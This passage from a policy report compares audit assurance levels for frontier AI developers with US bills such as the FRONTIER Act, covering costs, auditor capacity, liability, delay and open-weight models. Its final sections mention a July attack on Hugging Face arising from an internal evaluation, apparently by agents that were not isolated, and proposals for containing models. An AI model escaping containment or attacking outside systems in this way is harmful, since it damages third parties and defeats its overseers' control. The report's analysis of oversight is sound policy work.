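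| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records from all computing hardware | Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

| Level | Should detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents, basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
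| AAL-2 | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, basic security failures, broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting, undisclosed major training runs, changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties, compromised hardware |
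| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

The costs are loose estimates. The dates for the top two levels assume that large investments began soon after the proposal appeared in January 2026. At that time, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

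An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. Both conclusions are useful, but neither auditor could rule out that the company had a more dangerous model it had not disclosed. AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who expects the company to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

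### How the levels compare with Common Criteria

Like the Evaluation Assurance Levels of Common Criteria, the AALs grade how thoroughly an auditor has checked something, not how safe it is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

A Common Criteria laboratory examines one version of one product, whereas an AAL audit also covers the company, and does so more fully at each higher level. Brundage and colleagues give several reasons for auditing the company as well as the product. A company might submit its best-behaved model while staff use a riskier one internally, or it might change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A company with a well-protected public service may also store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

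Common Criteria grades how strong an attacker the product must resist, and the laboratory mostly relies on the vendor to cooperate, whereas the higher AALs grade how well the audit itself would withstand a dishonest developer. This difference makes sense because a firewall vendor gains little from hiding another product from the laboratory, but an AI developer could train or run a model without the auditor knowing.

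The AALs are much less developed than the Common Criteria levels. Common Criteria sets out the evaluator's tasks at each level in detail, and a national scheme reviews the work. Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches, so two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether an audit had reached AAL-2. They want auditors to compare a company with regulations and good practice as well as with its own claims. This would stop a company from doing well by promising little, as a vendor can with a Security Target that claims little. But they acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for such audits exist yet.

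### The price of six releases a year

A developer that releases six models a year and pays $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit of each would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million a year. A company with revenue of $500 million could afford this, since it would be 0.4% to 0.7% of revenue. An AAL-2 audit of the whole company might cost less than six separate audits, although each new model would still need some testing.

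Finding the auditors would be harder. If each audit occupies six specialists for eight weeks, six audits take 288 specialist-weeks, more than six people can do in a year. Ten developers with six audits each would need over 60 people. The teams need experts in hacking, biology, model evaluation and corporate governance, and many people with these skills own shares in AI companies or have recently worked for one. Releases also tend to come close together, and if four developers launched models in the same month, they would need 24 specialists at once.

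Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the auditing and letting specialists join audits as subcontractors. They also want regular public estimates of auditing capacity. Lawmakers would need these estimates before making audits compulsory, because overworked auditors are likely to be less thorough.

### From licensing models to licensing auditors

Early proposals would have required developers to get government permission. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress did not pass such a law, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be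 disastrous.

Outside testing still had support in June 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making third-party testing mandatory, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The main House proposals would license the assessors, which they call "independent verification organisations", instead of the models. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the nonprofit Fathom says it developed this approach. Officials would judge a handful of assessors instead of every new model, much as EU member states designate notified bodies and leave them to examine products.

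### The proposals before Congress

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June. In July they introduced a revised version of its safety provisions as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A third proposal, from Senate negotiators, has no published text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describe its terms. Anthropic has also shared a private draft with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

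| Proposal | Trigger | Assessor | Standard | Payment | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Verifier licensed by CAISI, twice a year | The developer's own framework, the act's rules and "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk | Developer hires the verifier | No direct power, but attorneys general can seek an injunction to enforce the rules |
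| FRONTIER Act (July) | Three tiers, based on computing power, revenue and spending | Outside auditor for large developers, plus a licensed verifier for very large ones | The developer's own framework; for very large developers, also "acceptable" mitigation | Developer hires both; the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
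| Senate draft (September) | Most advanced models | Government auditors, though negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests | "Reasonable" precautions against catastrophe | Not public | Yes, subject to challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (November) | Very large models, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Not public | Not public | Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt a model |

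Anthropic based its draft, including the trigger, on a framework it published in June. The company has an interest in the outcome because the rules would bind it and its competitors and override some state laws. The draft would also bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Earlier in 2026, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's models. Anthropic proposes requiring a court hearing before any shutdown, which would be a sensible protection for developers and their customers, but the company would be among the first to benefit.

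None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Most of the rest of the June draft became 11 narrower bills, none of which had reached the House floor by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that Senate negotiations were at a standstill.

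Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so its supporters will probably have to start again. They would also need President Trump's signature, and in September he suggested that existing powers were enough.

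Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a rival bill that goes further. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Senator Mark Warner has instead proposed a testing process led by NIST.

### How the FRONTIER Act sorts developers

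The FRONTIER Act is the closest of these proposals to a tiered conformity assessment. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's risks when it releases the model, which amounts to self-declaration. A "large" developer must also publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed verifier, which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months.

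These tiers depend on the developer's finances, not on how dangerous its models are. To count as large, a company must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For the top tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that has spent $3 billion on training but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier. If it used its model only internally, it would not have to publish even the basic report, though it would still have to report serious incidents and the government could order it to stop. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by requiring either high revenue or high spending, rather than both.

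The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. This seems to be a mistake for the computing power threshold. As algorithms improve, a developer could eventually build a dangerous model below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

In the top tier, mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $200 billion and estimates a 1% chance that it causes a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model would pass on a simple reading of the standard. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if the benefits went mainly to others. The verifier would also have little test evidence for the 1% estimate.

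The power to stop a model is more carefully drafted. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer can demand a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. If the bill had applied to the shutdown of Anthropic's models, the order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it.

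### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a different kind of assessor in an article for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu modelled the plan on FedRAMP, the US federal programme for cloud services. FedRAMP has traditionally sorted services into low, moderate and high impact levels, according to how much harm a security failure could do. Services at higher levels must meet more security requirements. An independent assessor usually tests whether a service meets them before an agency decides whether to authorise it.

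The plan would add an outside assessor to the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) applies its own benchmark without outside help. Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres to do the assessments, while government agencies make the final decision. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, so they could start sooner than a new organisation. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

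This would remove the usual conflict of interest between an assessor and its client but create a milder one. The centres depend on the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part, and might hesitate to call its benchmark poor. They would still be more independent than the agencies.

The comparison with FedRAMP also has limits. Cloud providers can read FedRAMP's requirements in advance, whereas the AI benchmark is secret. An agency that authorises a cloud service is deciding whether to use it, but a finding under the executive order determines only whether the government asks for early access to a model. Liu's plan would make that finding more reliable without giving anyone the power to act on it. The plan covers only hacking abilities, so it would not replace the broader audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

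Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most capable models. A small security firm left off the list could then find out why, and the change would require no new assessors.

### Whether there is a standard to certify against

Critics of compulsory assessment point out that there is no agreed definition of a safe frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, warns that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Fathom, which supports such audits, also says the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs.

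King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods and could update them as the science improved. According to Fathom (2026), competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of those whose work failed in practice.

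This reply is only partly convincing. Before granting a licence, the Commerce Department must find every element of a verifier's plan adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. To make that finding honestly, officials would need much of the knowledge that the critics say is missing. If they refused every application, no developer would need a verifier, because the duty to use one begins a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If they approved weak plans, developers could choose the least demanding verifier, as vendors have been able to do with Common Criteria laboratories.

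Commerce would also need experts to make these decisions. An essay on LessWrong objects in its title that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill provides for a new under secretary, but its official summary mentions no budget. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*.

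The lack of a standard is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a weaker one against requiring audits. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether it left out bad results and whether it protects its model weights. Lawmakers could require these checks now and add pass marks for particular dangers as testing methods improve.

### False confidence

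An audit can also make people trust a company too much. An audit at AAL-1, the lowest of four levels, cannot detect deliberate concealment, but a hospital manager who sees "independently audited" in an advertisement is unlikely to know that. The word "high" on an EU cybersecurity certificate can mislead buyers in the same way.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its level, scope and limits, and that its conclusions lapse automatically when the system changes too much. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives a verifier seven days to file a new report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. These rules help people who read the report. To help everyone else, the government could restrict how companies advertise their audits.

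False confidence would do more damage if an audit also protected the developer from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would make nearly everyone worse off. The FRONTIER Act shields the verifier instead. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

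A careless verifier therefore mainly risks losing its licence. Commerce must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious warnings harder to notice.

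### Delay

If a developer releases a model about every two months and each must wait eight weeks for approval, customers will always be almost a full release behind. The delay also affects people who would use the model to find security flaws or design medicines.

This objection applies to the 2023 licensing proposals and to any law that requires approval before each release, but hardly to the House proposals, which let a developer release a model without waiting for the verifier. Assessors can also do much of their work early. A company's security and decision-making change slowly, so an auditor who already knows them can concentrate on what is new in each model.

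Without a required approval, however, a model could be in use for months before the next scheduled report on it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. For less urgent problems, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether this is adequate. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the recommended fix, although Commerce's regulations could. Fathom welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

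A reasonable compromise would be to require a short assessment before release only when a model crosses a defined threshold, such as a large improvement in biological or hacking skills. Other releases could go ahead under continuing supervision. Developers would face some delay in releasing their most capable models, where mistakes are likely to do the most harm.

### Capture by large companies

Large companies can absorb the cost of audits more easily than small ones. A $600,000 audit would take 0.012% of the revenue of a company with revenue of $5 billion, but 12% of the revenue of a start-up with revenue of $5 million. The House proposals largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers from audits, but the exemption creates the gap described above.

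The leading developers' influence over the rules is a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed federal rules, and they know more about the technology than most of the officials who would enforce those rules. Lawmakers need that knowledge, but they should be wary when a company's proposal defines the dangers narrowly or would stop states from acting. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk reports, audits or incident reports. If the federal standard were weak, states could not adopt a stronger one, which is presumably why Trahan's rewrite would override only weaker state laws.

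The verifiers could also become too close to the companies that hire them. The bill requires them to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and congressional auditors would report on this every year. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, which is the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objects that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. The risk is real because competitors may share an auditor. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose security rules, and large developers can require auditors to read sensitive material on site and take no copies. Companies already accept similar arrangements when potential buyers inspect their records before a merger.

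### Open-weight and foreign models

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so an assessor has to consider what the model could do without them. A check before release is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models, because an order to withdraw one later would have almost no effect.

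The FRONTIER Act partly recognises this. It treats the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" that calls for a new risk assessment, even if the model has not changed. An emergency order would also normally cover altered versions of the original model, but officials could not find and delete every copy.

The bill could be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It covers companies that operate in American or foreign commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans, but it would be difficult to fine a company with no American assets or to send a verifier to its offices. Strict rules might then move users towards models that nobody has checked.

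Governments can reduce this problem by buying only audited models, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and banks and hospitals could do the same. These rules would not stop a criminal from downloading a foreign model. A domestic law would still reduce the danger from American models, so it is worth having while governments seek an international agreement to cover the others. The objection that the law would miss foreign models would be much stronger if assessment delayed American models long enough for less careful foreign developers to take the lead.

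### Models used only inside the company

A check before release does not address models that the developer never releases, or internal evaluations like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Strict pre-release approval could make the problem worse, because a developer that could not get approval to sell its strongest model might instead use it internally, for example to build the next one.

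*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, sought to add rules on containing models. The bill already requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. For very large developers, the verifier's work must cover internal use as well as released models. The bill also lets the secretary restrict a model's development or internal use in an emergency.

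These powers depend on someone knowing that the model exists. An AAL-1 audit of a released product would probably not reveal an undisclosed internal model, and an AAL-2 audit could miss one too. AAL-3 should reveal a major undisclosed training run, but it may not be possible before 2027. Until then, outsiders will have to rely partly on the developer's list of its models, along with whistleblowers and penalties for omissions.

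Internal use is the best reason to assess the whole company continuously rather than certify each model. An auditor already working with OpenAI in July could have asked how it knew that its agents were isolated from one another, and tested the answer before the evaluation began. That auditor might still have missed the weakness, but an assessor who waited for a finished product would have had no chance to find it.
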